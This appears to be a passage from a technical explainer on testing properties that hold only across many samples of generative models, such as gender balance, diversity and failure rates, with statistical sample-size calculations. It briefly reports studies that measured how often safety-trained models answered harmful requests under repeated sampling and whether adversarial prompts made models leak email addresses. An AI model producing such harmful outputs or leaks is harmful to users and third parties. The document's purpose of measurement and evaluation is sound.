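# Verifying properties that only hold across many samples of a generative model

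## Why one output cannot show how a model samples

A generative model produces text, images or other data by drawing at random from a probability distribution learned in training. Most checks cover one output at a time, such as whether an answer is correct or an image is obscene. But some requirements concern how often a model produces certain kinds of output. These include balanced representation of groups, a fair spread of viewpoints, a minimum level of variety, and stated probabilities that match how often the model is right.

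Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, had Gemma-2-9B-IT, a nine-billion-parameter language model from Google, write children's stories that begin "Once upon a time there was a lawyer". Only 18% of the stories had a female lawyer. Women made up 41% of real US lawyers in 2024, up from 36% ten years earlier, according to American Bar Association figures reported in *Male lawyers may no longer outnumber female lawyers within 20 years* (So, 2024). A story about a male lawyer is a perfectly good children's story, so any fault would lie in the proportion of female lawyers across many stories, which a single story cannot show.

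The right share is a separate question. Smith and colleagues aimed for parity between male and female characters, not 41%, and then retrained the model to bring its output closer to that goal.

### Samples, temperature and expectation

A prompt is the text a user gives a model, and a sample is one output the model returns. A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Before the conversion, the program divides each score $s_i$ by a setting called the temperature, $T$, so the probability of token $i$ is proportional to $e^{s_i/T}$. At a temperature of 1, the model draws with the probabilities it learned. Below 1, probability shifts from unlikely tokens to likely ones. At 0, the model always picks the top-scoring token (greedy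 decoding), so the same prompt gives the same text every time.

Sampling temperature affects how often the model makes the lawyer a woman. Suppose, to simplify, that the lawyer's gender depended on a single token, with probabilities of 0.82 for male and 0.18 for female. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which reduces the female share from 18% to about 5%. At a temperature of 0, the model never produces a female lawyer. Smith and colleagues list low-temperature sampling among the causes of skewed output, along with unbalanced training data and fine-tuning on human preferences.

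A model's sampling distribution gives the probability of each possible output for a given prompt and fixed settings. The 18% therefore applies only to Gemma with that opening line and those settings. Changing the temperature or the opening line changes the distribution, even though the weights stay the same.

An expectation is the average of some number over the sampling distribution. If $h(x)$ is 1 when story $x$ has a female lawyer and 0 when it does not, then the expectation

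$$\mathbb{E}_p[h(x)] = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x)$$

is simply the probability that the model writes a story with a female lawyer. Smith and colleagues used a slightly richer code, with −1 for a male character, 0 for an ambiguous one and 1 for a female one. The expectation is then the female share minus the male share, and parity means an expectation of zero. The rule that gives each story its number or label is an attribute function. It works on one story at a time. The requirement applies only to the average.

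### What a per-output check leaves out

A per-output check accepts or rejects one output without looking at any other. Whether it is a keyword filter, a trained classifier or a panel of lawyers, it defines a set $A$ of acceptable outputs. A model passes if everything it can produce lies in $A$, that is, if every $x$ with $p(x) > 0$ belongs to $A$. This condition depends only on whether each $p(x)$ is zero, so two models that can produce the same outputs get the same result, even if they produce them at very different frequencies. If $A$ contains both the stories about male lawyers and the stories about female ones, a model that makes the lawyer female in 18% of its stories passes, and so does a model that does so in 50% or 0.1%.

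Making $A$ stricter does not help much. If the check rejects every story about a male lawyer, the share of women among the accepted stories rises to 100%. Rejecting only some of those stories, such as the ones in which the lawyer is called Tom, raises the share by an amount that depends on how often the model writes about Tom, which the check cannot measure.

At any temperature above 0, a language model can in principle produce any string of tokens, because the conversion from scores to probabilities never gives exactly zero. The exception is a model whose settings cut off unlikely tokens. Without such a cut-off, all models with the same vocabulary can produce the same outputs, and a good model differs from a terrible one only in how often it produces each of them.

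Testers usually run a check on many outputs, perhaps a thousand, and report the pass rate. This rate estimates an expectation, so it already measures the sampling distribution, but only for the attribute that the check scores. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) relays a case from a study by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. This is a single case, reported second-hand, but accuracy can stay level while diversity falls because a system that repeats one good answer scores as well as one that gives many different good answers.

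### How much one sample reveals

Suppose a tester has one story about a lawyer and knows it is equally likely to have come from either of two models. One model makes the lawyer female in 18% of its stories and the other in 50%, but the models are otherwise identical. How often can the tester identify which model wrote the story?

The answer depends on the total variation distance between the two sampling distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

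$$D_{TV}(p,q) = \sup_E |p(E) - q(E)|.$$

Here the event with the largest difference is "the lawyer is female", so the total variation distance is 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32. No method of guessing from one sample which distribution produced it can be right with probability above $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + D_{TV})$, a standard result that *The matrix-vector complexity of $Ax=b$* (2026) reviews and credits to Canonne. The limit here is 66%, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

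The best method is to name the balanced model if the lawyer is female and the skewed model otherwise. It is right 50% of the time when the story came from the balanced model and 82% of the time when it came from the skewed one, so 66% on average. Neither closer reading nor a better classifier can improve on this, because the bound covers every possible method. If the balanced model were replaced by one that matched the profession, at 41% female, the ceiling would be 61.5%. With a hundred stories, the count of female lawyers would usually be near 50 for the balanced model and near 18 for the skewed one, so the tester would seldom confuse the two.

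People who work with language models run into this. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers about how they judge prompts and models on open-ended tasks. One called it a "huge problem" that a single output from one model could just as well have come from another. Another enlisted their husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand in ChatGPT hundreds of times to see the rarer behaviour. We can't tell how common the difficulty is from 13 interviews, ten of them with PhD students. But Reif and colleagues also cite earlier work in which users settled on a prompt after one success, or dropped a promising one after one failure.

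Total variation distance measures how easily a tester can tell two models apart. For the cost of turning one model into another, researchers more often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right],$$

the average, over outputs of the new model $q$, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become than under the old model $p$. Since the two lawyer models differ only in their shares, the sum has just two terms. Going from 18% to 50% costs 0.50 ln(0.50/0.18) + 0.50 ln(0.50/0.82), or about 0.26. Going from 18% to 41% costs about 0.14, roughly half as much. Unlike total variation distance, the KL divergence depends on the direction: from 50% to 18% it is 0.22. It is infinite if the new model produces anything that the old one never could. Smith and colleagues use it to choose among the many models that would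 meet a given target, and look for the one closest to the original.

### Hard rules, rates of failure and distributional properties

Some requirements apply to every output. For example, code must compile, or a reply must not reveal a password. One violation shows that the model breaks the requirement, and checking each output separately is the right way to find one.

A language model can produce almost anything with some tiny probability, so developers often have to settle for limiting the rate of bad outputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how misleading a single output can be about that rate. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training, without trying to get around the training, and had an automatic judge score the answers. With one greedy output per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6%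 of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 samples per request at a temperature of 1, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6% and 63.9%.

These figures depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. False alarms probably do not explain most of the result, since the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, though its error rate could differ between models. Small rates also matter at scale. Angell and colleagues point out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, yield one harmful output a day on average.

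A failure rate is a property of the sampling distribution, so no one can determine it from one output. But each failure is wrong by itself, so a judge can recognise a harmful answer without seeing any others. A perfect filter that blocked every such answer would reduce the rate to zero. A per-output check can therefore enforce a limit on the failure rate, even though it cannot measure how close the unfiltered model comes to that limit.

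A filter that checks outputs one at a time cannot enforce a distributional property, because no single output can satisfy or violate it. Reif and colleagues give an example with no social stakes. When asked for a short biography of a made-up historical figure, a language model named most of its characters Elara. This fault, if it is one, is visible only to someone who reads many of the biographies. It is a mild form of mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the many valid possibilities.

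One way to tell a failure rate from a distributional property is to imagine deleting every output that counts against the requirement. If the requirement is about harmful answers, the remaining outputs meet it perfectly. But deleting every story with a male lawyer leaves the stories just as lopsided in the other direction, and deleting every story with an Elara may leave the next most common name in her place. The same topic can give rise to both kinds of requirement. A story in which the narrator explains that women make bad lawyers is objectionable on its own, and a developer can limit the rate of such stories with a filter, but the filter would leave the 18% roughly unchanged.

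### Properties that belong to sets of executions

Computer security researchers met the same difficulty earlier. Traditionally, a program's specification describes its permitted executions. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls the record of one execution a trace and defines a trace property as a set of traces. A system has the property if all of its traces are in the set. For example, "never write to the network after reading from a file" is a trace property. Checking it is like checking a model's outputs one at a time, because each execution can be examined separately for a violation.

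Clarkson and Schneider use response time to show that some requirements are not trace properties. A one-second limit on the mean response time within each execution is a trace property, but the same limit on the mean over all executions is not, because whether a ten-second delay is acceptable depends on how fast the other executions are. They therefore define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces, in effect a list of the whole systems that the requirement allows. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023) dates the name to 2008 but notes that research on particular cases is much older. One of the survey's examples comes from error-correcting codes, where any two code words must differ in some minimum number of places.

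Two of Clarkson and Schneider's results carry over to generative models. Removing behaviours from a system never breaks a trace property, since the remaining traces were all acceptable before. It can break a hyperproperty, however. For example, removing the fast executions can raise the mean response time above one second. A developer who blocks some harmless-looking outputs cannot cause a new violation of any per-output rule, but may well change the share of female lawyers in the model's outputs.

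The other result is that no finite set of observations can strictly refute the requirement that the mean time be below a second, because further fast executions could still bring the mean down. Likewise, a thousand stories in a row about male lawyers are logically consistent with a model that writes about male lawyers half the time, but they are so improbable under that model that no sensible tester would believe it. A single leaked password refutes outright a hard rule against leaking passwords, but evidence about frequencies is always statistical.

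Hyperproperties are an imperfect fit for sampling because a plain set of traces records which executions are possible but not how likely each one is. Clarkson and Schneider address this by writing the probabilities into the states of the system. *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) instead introduces a logic that can compare probabilities across executions. It can express the requirement, for instance, that the probability of each public output be the same for every value of a secret input. A program that gives only allowed outputs can still violate this requirement, and an attacker who runs it many times could then infer the secret from how often each output appears.

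Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour also give an algorithm that decides exactly whether a Markov chain meets such a requirement. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each to the next, and the algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the chain. In principle a language model is a Markov chain whose state is the text so far. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{1000}$ possible texts of 200 tokens, which is too many for the algorithm to handle, so a tester who wants to know the share of female lawyers in the model's stories has to sample stories and count.

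## Writing a requirement on the sampling distribution

Before anyone counts stories, someone has to write down what the count should show. "Stories about lawyers should be gender-balanced" is too vague to test. Two testers could use different opening lines, disagree about a lawyer named Sam, and argue over whether 46% is close enough to half. A testable requirement has five parts:

- the prompts it covers
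- the attribute function that labels each output
- the target distribution, meaning the share that each label should have
- the tolerance, meaning the largest deviation from the target that still counts as meeting it
- the unit over which the tester pools outputs, such as one prompt, one user or all of a model's traffic

Smith and colleagues supply most of these for the lawyer stories. They set no tolerance because they wanted to compare models, not to pass or fail them. The version below adds a tolerance and a minimum share of stories that the attribute function must be able to label.

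| Part | Requirement for the lawyer stories |
|---|---|
| Prompts | One fixed request for a story of three to five paragraphs in words a three-year-old would understand, opening "Once upon a time there was a lawyer named", at a temperature of 1 and with at most 200 tokens |
| Attribute function | Female, male or undetermined, judged by a pronoun at the start of the second sentence or, failing that, by a title or first name in the first sentence |
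| Target | 50% female and 50% male among the labelled stories |
| Tolerance | 5 percentage points, with at least 90% of stories labelled |
| Unit | All stories from this one prompt, whoever requests them |

With 18% female characters, Gemma fails by a wide margin. The exact wording of the prompt belongs in the requirement because small changes affect the results. When Smith and colleagues added a sentence asking for male and female characters with roughly equal probability, the imbalance shrank but did not disappear.

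The attribute function must be specified just as carefully. In one story that Smith and colleagues print, the lawyer's name is Sam and the first pronoun, "he", comes in the third sentence. Their rule does not reach that sentence, so the label depends on how a software package classifies the name Sam. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, instead restricted their labelling program to explicit evidence in the text and forbade it to infer anything from names.

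The undetermined stories can also open a loophole. Because Smith and colleagues score them as 0 and aim for an average of zero, a model would hit the target exactly if it never revealed the lawyer's gender, or if it wrote 4% female lawyers, 4% male ones and 92% of unknown gender. The requirement should specify in advance whether such a model is acceptable. Zheng and colleagues report the share of outputs they could label, and separately report the make-up of the labelled ones. The 90% minimum in the table serves a similar purpose.

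An attribute can also be a quantity. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) counted words in 62,711 children's stories that language models wrote for a son or a daughter. Agency words (roughly, assertiveness and achievement) and communion words (warmth and care) each appeared in more than 98% of the stories in both groups, so a yes-or-no label would have shown almost no difference. But the ratio of agency words to communion words was 16.3% higher in the stories for sons.

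### How pooling hides opposite imbalances

Suppose Gemma made 82% of its nurses female. With lawyers at 18%, women would be half of the characters across equal numbers of lawyer and nurse stories, so a parity requirement on the pooled stories would pass the model despite a strong stereotype in each profession. Smith and colleagues avoid this by setting parity separately for each profession. Their overall score averages the absolute gap between the male and female shares across professions, which gives 0.64 in this example instead of zero.

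Averaging absolute gaps can still dilute a single bad case. If seven professions were at parity and an eighth were always male, the score would be 0.125, the same as if all eight had split about 56 to 44. A separate tolerance for each profession would catch the eighth.

Pooling over all traffic makes the result depend on what users request as well as on the model. If three-quarters of the requests were for lawyers and the rest for nurses, the pooled female share would be 34%, and it would change with the mix of requests even if the model stayed the same. The figure may still matter to someone who cares about what the public reads.

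Pooling can also hide differences between users. A system that remembers its users might write only male lawyers for one user and only female lawyers for another, yet be balanced overall. A requirement for each user has to concern the probabilities behind that user's stories, not the stories themselves, because even a perfectly balanced model will write ten lawyers of the same gender for one in 512 users who request ten stories.

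### Fixed averages

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, write requirements as fixed averages. A feature $\phi_i$ gives each output a number, and the requirement sets the expectation of that number:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\phi_i(x)] = \bar\mu_i.$$

In their example, one feature, with a target average of 1.0, is 1 if a text is about sports. Another, with a target of 0.5, is 1 if the text mentions a female character. An average of zeros and ones can reach 1 only if every output scores 1, so the sports target is a rule for each output, which they call a pointwise constraint. A target of 0 is also pointwise, because it forbids the feature in every output. Any target in between is a distributional constraint. One specification can contain both kinds. For example, in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency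 Trade-offs*, Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) aim to generate biographies only of scientists, half of them women.

The two kinds of constraint also change a model differently. Like Smith and colleagues, Khalifa and colleagues choose the distribution closest to the original model in KL divergence among those that meet the constraints. With only pointwise constraints, this is the original model with the forbidden outputs removed and the other probabilities scaled up. A developer can get the same result by sampling from the original model until an output passes. With a target of 50% female lawyers, no output has to be removed. Each story about a female lawyer becomes about 2.8 times as likely (0.50/0.18), and each story about a male lawyer becomes 0.61 times as likely (0.50/0.82). The developer has to estimate the original model's 18% share of female lawyers first, because both factors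 depend on it.

A limit on harmful answers is an inequality, for example that the average rate must be at most 0.1%. Requiring an average of exactly 0.1% would be odd, because a model that never gave a harmful answer would fail.

Several averages together can describe the shape of a distribution. For models that design proteins, Smith and colleagues set targets for up to 99 averages at once, based on natural proteins. Each average was the share of proteins whose content of two structural elements, helices and strands, fell below a given pair of cut-offs. Some combinations of targets are impossible to meet, such as requiring that all of a model's biographies of popes be true and that half of them be about women.

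### Many groups, and pairs of outputs

When a target covers several groups, the tester has to combine the deviations into one number before applying a tolerance, and the result can depend on the formula. For Gemma's lawyers, measured against parity, the largest deviation is 0.32. The mean absolute error, used in Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, is also 0.32. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, add up the squared deviations, which gives 0.20. Zheng and colleagues get 0.08 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and runs from 0 to 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, Gemma would therefore fail on the first three measures and pass on the fourth.

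Taking the largest deviation limits the error for every group, but it protects small groups only weakly. If there are 100 groups with a target of 1% each, and a model leaves out 50 of them and doubles the rest, no share is off by more than one percentage point, although half of the groups are missing. The total variation distance, at 0.5, would show the problem, and so would a tolerance proportional to each group's target. Matching each attribute separately also doesn't constrain combinations, so half of the characters could be women and half over sixty without a single woman over sixty. A later section covers multi-group proportional representation, a measure that takes the worst case over a family of such groups.

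Some requirements concern how outputs relate to each other. In four stories that Smith and colleagues print from the original Gemma, the doctor, the lawyer and the pilot are all named Ben. One way to limit such repetition is to draw two outputs independently, score their similarity $s$ and cap the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,x'\sim p}[s(x,x')] \le c.$$

If $s$ is 1 when the two characters share a name and 0 otherwise, its expectation is the probability of a repeated name. The average of a fixed single-output attribute cannot express this probability. Suppose one model always writes Ben and another always writes Sam, so each repeats its name with probability 1. A system that picks one of the two models at random for each story repeats a name with probability 0.5. If the average of a single-output attribute matched the probability of repetition, it would be 1 for each model and therefore also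 1 for the system, whose average is midway between theirs. Khalifa and colleagues measure repetition with Self-BLEU, which scores the overlap in short word sequences between each text and the other texts in the sample. In a larger sample, each text has more texts to overlap with, so a requirement based on Self-BLEU also has to fix the sample size.

### Representative generation

The target can also come from the training data. *Representative Language Generation* (Peale, Raman and Reingold, 2025) studies when a generator can match the group shares in the examples it has seen while producing something new. It builds on a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024. An adversary secretly picks a language from a known list, where a language is any infinite set of valid strings, such as all valid Java code. The adversary reveals the strings one at a time, and the generator produces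 a string after each one. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces is valid and new. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that success is possible for any countable list of languages. But a generator can succeed while producing only a narrow subset of the language, much as an image model trained on many kinds of animal might draw only cats.

Peale and colleagues therefore have the generator output a probability distribution $\mu_t$ at each step $t$. If $x_1^*,\dots,x_d^*$ are the distinct examples so far and $A_1, A_2, \dots$ are the groups, the generator is $\alpha$-representative when, at every step,

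$$\max_i \left|\Pr_{x\sim\mu_t}[x\in A_i] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathbf{1}[x_j^*\in A_i]\right| \le \alpha.$$

If a third of the examples were cats, a third dogs and a third rabbits, the generator would have to produce roughly a third of each. It could do this easily by repeating the examples at random, but doing it with strings that are both valid and new is difficult. Representation has to hold from the start because the generator can calculate the group shares, but validity only has to hold eventually because the generator cannot always confirm that a new string is valid.

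Peale and colleagues prove that with finitely many languages and finitely many non-overlapping groups, some fixed number of distinct examples is enough, whichever language the adversary picks. With a countably infinite list of languages, the generator still succeeds, but the number of examples it needs depends on the language. Success in the limit is possible even with infinitely many overlapping groups if, roughly, only finitely many valid strings belong to groups that can run out.

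Without that condition, the requirement can be impossible to meet even for a single known language. Suppose every group is finite and each is far larger than all the earlier ones combined. The adversary reveals the groups one after another. Whenever a group is complete, it makes up most of the examples so far, so the generator must give it a large share of the output, but the group has no new members left to produce.

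Another of their results bears on per-output checks. Suppose the generator can learn about the language and the groups only by asking whether a particular string is valid or belongs to a particular group, with finitely many questions at each step. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that such questions are enough for validity alone. For representation with any $\alpha$ below one half, Peale and colleagues prove that no single generator can succeed in every case, even with only one possible language and two groups, because finitely many answers about individual strings cannot show whether a group still has infinitely many valid members or is about to run out. These are worst-case results about adversaries and infinite languages, so a trained model could still match group shares in practice.

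### Limits on the gap between appearances

Cheng, Ruess and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs*, set requirements on the order of outputs. They treat all the images a service produces, for all its users, as one sequence. To check gender fairness among business leaders, they first remove every image that does not show a business leader or in which the gender is unrecognisable. Each gender must then appear within the first $\beta$ remaining images, and again within $\beta$ images of each appearance. To assess the fairness of the generator itself, they count only images from neutral prompts, which for gender include "a poor person" but not "an economically disadvantaged young lady".

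A gap bound implies a bound on frequency. Each group appears at least once in every $\beta$ images, so its long-run share is at least $1/\beta$. With $G$ groups, the most common one can take at most $1-(G-1)/\beta$, and the difference between the largest and smallest shares is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{G-1}{\beta}\right)-\frac{1}{\beta} = 1-\frac{G}{\beta}.$$

For two groups and a gap of 5, the difference can be as large as 0.6. A service that repeatedly produced four men and then one woman would always meet the requirement, but its output would be 20% women, barely better than Gemma's 18%.

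A perfectly balanced model would fail. If each image is independently male or female with probability one half, any block of five images is all male with probability 1/32, and such a block is certain to occur in an endless sequence. The same holds for any finite gap, although the wait grows quickly. On average, it takes $2^\beta-1$ images to get a run of $\beta$ images of the same gender, which is 31 images for a gap of 5 and about a million for a gap of 20. A service that produces a million images a day would violate a gap of 20 about once a day.

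Gap bounds and frequency targets are therefore different kinds of requirement, and neither implies the other in the form people usually want. Strict alternation between men and women satisfies both, but the system then has to track what it produced last. A model that draws each output independently doesn't do this, so Cheng and colleagues' enforcement algorithm, covered in a later section, keeps its own counters. However, it is easier to show that a service has violated a gap bound than a frequency target, since five men in a row prove that it has broken a gap of 5.

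Cheng and colleagues tested ChatGPT with the image model DALL·E 3 on sequences of at least 40 images. The smallest gap that held for both genders was about 5 for successful business leaders and between 13 and 20 for poor people, among whom women were much rarer. The result for business leaders is about what fair coin tosses would give, since the longest run of heads in 40 tosses averages between four and five. But a gap of 13 implies a run of at least 12 men, which would occur in fewer than one in 200 such sequences if the draws were fair and independent.

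### The dispute over targets

Zheng and colleagues asked each of six recent models 30 times for a character who is a chief executive in the United States. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and an equal split would be 50%. All six models exceed all three figures, but by very different amounts, and the outputs are not enough to determine which figure is right.

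The case for matching workforce shares is that they are accurate. Jiang and colleagues point out that real statistics matter in uses such as medical diagnosis. Someone simulating a labour market would also want most builders to be men, as 96% of US construction and extraction workers are. Many models would still have to change to meet this target, because they tend to exaggerate real imbalances. Women are 21% of US software developers, but Jiang and colleagues found that one model made software developers female only 8% of the time. The objection is that workforce shares partly reflect discrimination and unequal access to training. Zheng and colleagues argue that accurate statistics about who holds a job do not show who should hold it in fiction. The shares also go out of date. The proportion of lawyers who are women, for example, has been rising.

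Zheng and colleagues favour the shares of the resident population for everyday prompts that name a job and a place. Their argument has four steps:

1. An invented character has no true gender, so the thing to assess is how often people of each kind appear in the role.
2. The prompt names a country, so its residents are the people whose representation counts.
3. Nothing in the prompt gives a reason to weight one resident above another, so each counts equally.
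4. Census data then supply the numbers.

The target is therefore 49.8% women for every job, including both chief executives and nurses. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the second and third steps are moral premises that others may reject. The fourth step can fail for lack of data. Of the 12 places they studied, only five had usable figures for race or ethnicity, and only six had them for sexual orientation.

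Equal shares require no statistics and don't carry over inequality from the job market. They also make small groups visible. Under population shares, a group that makes up 1% of the population would appear in only one story in a hundred, and most readers would never see it. The difference between equal and population shares is negligible for two genders but can be huge for race or religion. Because every category gets the same share regardless of its size, the result depends on how the categories are defined. Jiang and colleagues use five racial categories, so an even split raises Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander to 20%. Splitting any category in two would raise its members' combined share without any change in the population.

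To measure how much the choice of target matters, Zheng and colleagues generated 51,840 characters across 12 places and six roles. They scored the characters' race, religion and sexual orientation against population shares and then against equal shares, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher scores are further from the target. Changing the target moved the score for a typical combination of place, role and attribute by 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the model. The models' overall scores fell by only 0.04 to 0.07, because rises and falls largely cancelled out. Every model was far from both targets, with overall scores of at least 0.46. The prompts required the models to state each attribute, so the scores may not hold for stories in which a model can leave attributes out.

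Corrective shares deliberately go beyond parity. If a child hears half of their stories from a model and 18% of the lawyers in the other half are female, the model would have to make 82% of its lawyers female for the child to hear about as many female lawyers as male ones. On this view, balancing only the model's output leaves the stereotype in place. But the calculation requires knowing what else the child hears, and the answer differs from child to child. Zheng and colleagues argue that anyone who sets a corrective target has to state its objective, the groups affected, the size and basis of the adjustment, and which groups' shares will shrink. The high proportion of women among the invented chief executives could be a deliberate correction or an accident of training, and no one can tell whether it is too high without a declared target.

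These positions conflict less if the target can depend on the prompt. A children's story, a labour-market simulation and a historical scene have different purposes, and a single rule can fail badly, as it did when Google's Gemini image generator added racial diversity to historical scenes. Nizam and Davis let the user choose equal shares, real statistics or a custom target for each image prompt. A language model looks up the statistics and records its sources and its confidence. For prompts with no relevant statistics, such as "a happy person", the system defaults to equal shares of six skin tones.

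Nizam and Davis do not claim that the chosen target is fair. Their system lets a user choose a biased target, but it also lets others inspect and dispute the choice. A developer who can pick a target for each prompt could pick the one that the model already meets, so a test means little unless the developer declares the targets before anyone samples the outputs. The same five parts apply when the labels are opinions, though definitions of pluralism, covered in a later section, add further ways to choose the target.

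## Testing a requirement and counting the samples it takes

The lawyer requirement allows between 45% and 55% female characters among the labelled stories. The number of stories needed to test it depends largely on what the tester wants to show.

### Reversing the burden of proof

The usual significance test assumes that the true share is exactly 50%, and rejects that assumption if a balanced model would produce a count at least as lopsided as the observed one less than 5% of the time. With ten stories, that happens only if at most one lawyer is female or at most one is male. Gemma, at 18%, would avoid rejection 56% of the time because ten stories are too few. If testers treat "no significant deviation" as a pass, developers have an incentive to test as few stories as possible. Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With a million stories, a model that makes 49.5% of its lawyers female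 would almost certainly fail, although it is well within the tolerance.

Equivalence testing assumes that the model breaks the requirement until the tester collects enough evidence to reject that assumption. Drug regulators use it to decide whether a generic drug acts like the original. In the lawyer example, the tester separately tests the possibilities that the share is 45% or less and that it is 55% or more, each with a 5% error rate. The model passes only if the tester can reject both. This is the same as calculating a 90% confidence interval and checking that all of it lies between 45% and 55%. A model outside the tolerance then passes at most 5% of the time. Ten stories are too few for any model to pass, whatever share the tester observes.

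The sample size follows from the standard error of the observed share, which is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ stories when the true share is near 50%. To keep false passes at 5%, the tester must require the observed share to be at least 1.645 standard errors inside each limit. For a perfectly balanced model to pass 90% of the time (a power of 90%), the range of passing results must also extend 1.645 standard errors to either side of 50%. The tolerance of 5 points therefore has to cover 3.29 standard errors:

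$$3.29\times\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\left(\frac{3.29\times 0.5}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 1{,}080.$$

With that many stories, the model passes if the observed share is between 47.5% and 52.5%. If the attribute function can label only 90% of the stories, the tester has to generate about 1,200. The calculation accounts only for sampling error. Labelling mistakes, discussed in a later section, can also shift the observed share, and generating more stories does not reduce that shift.

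Equivalence testing doesn't take many more samples than a well-designed significance test, which needs about 1,050 stories for a 90% chance of catching a model whose true rate is 45%. A tester who uses too few stories in an equivalence test will tend to fail good models, rather than pass bad ones as with a significance test.

The figure of 1,080 stories is a best case because it assumes a true share of exactly 50%. At a true share of 48%, a 90% chance of passing takes about 2,400 stories, and at 46% it takes about 21,000, because the tester then has to tell 46% from 45%. A developer can therefore test with far fewer stories by aiming for the middle of the range. Narrowing the tolerance to one point raises the number to about 27,000, even for a balanced model.

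A per-output rule, such as never revealing a password, takes far fewer samples to test. A model that broke the rule in 1% of its outputs would produce 300 outputs without a violation only 4.9% of the time ($0.99^{300}$). So 300 outputs without a violation show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. To allow one violation and keep the same bound, a tester needs about 475 outputs.

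The gap widens as the requirements get stricter. Bounding the failure rate at 0.1% instead of 1% takes ten times as many clean outputs, or 3,000. Tightening the tolerance on the lawyers from 5 points to 0.5 takes a hundred times as many stories, or 108,000. Counts of rare events vary less than counts of common ones. In 300 outputs, an observed rate has a standard error of 0.6 points if the true rate is 1%, and 2.9 points if it is 50%.

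### Many prompts and many groups

If the model must be within tolerance on each of 100 professions, the tester can run each equivalence test at the ordinary 5% level. An unacceptable model has at least one profession outside the tolerance, and that profession has at most a 5% chance of passing its test. But if each test has 90% power, a model with perfect balance in all 100 professions would pass every test only about once in 38,000 attempts. To give that model a 90% chance of passing overall, the tester needs about 99.9% power for each profession, which takes about 2,440 stories per profession, or 244,000 in total.

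False passes do add up if the tester publishes a list of the professions that passed. If all 100 shares were exactly 45%, five professions would make the list on average. Similarly, using ordinary significance tests to search for faults in 100 perfectly balanced professions would produce five false alarms on average, and at least one 99% of the time. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of claims, so each of the 100 tests gets an error rate of 0.05% instead of 5%. It works even when the tests are related, because the chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the individual chances. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) divides the permitted error this way among the parts of a complicated requirement.

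The correction raises the number of stories needed per profession from 1,080 to about 2,440 for 100 professions and about 3,700 for 10,000, so the number grows much more slowly than the number of professions. Adding groups requires even fewer extra stories, because the tester can label the same stories for gender, race and age. The added groups still make each test stricter, because they add claims.

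Generating more stories per prompt does not correct for an unrepresentative choice of prompts. Suppose the share of female characters varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a tester wants the average over all the prompts that users might send. If the tester generates 1,080 stories from each of 50 randomly chosen prompts, or 54,000 in total, the average has a standard error of 2.8 points, nearly all of it from the choice of prompts. One story from each of 1,080 random prompts would give a standard error of about 1.5 points with a fiftieth as many stories. But one story per prompt cannot show whether opposite imbalances in different prompts cancel out in the average, so testing a requirement that applies to each prompt takes many stories from each.

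A tester can also estimate what fraction of prompts fail. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) did this in *BEAVER* with a program that calculates guaranteed limits on the probability of a bad response to a given prompt. They defined a set of prompts by combining ordinary requests with adversarial instructions, drew 300 at random, ran the program on each and calculated a confidence interval from the number that failed. In their privacy task, a prompt failed if the model would reveal one of a list of leaked email addresses with a probability above 10%. For each of five models, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the full set fail. If all 300 had passed, the arithmetic used for clean outputs would have put the failing fraction below about 1%. The guarantee covers only this set of prompts, which they built from 50 requests.

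### Why testing many categories is cheaper than learning them

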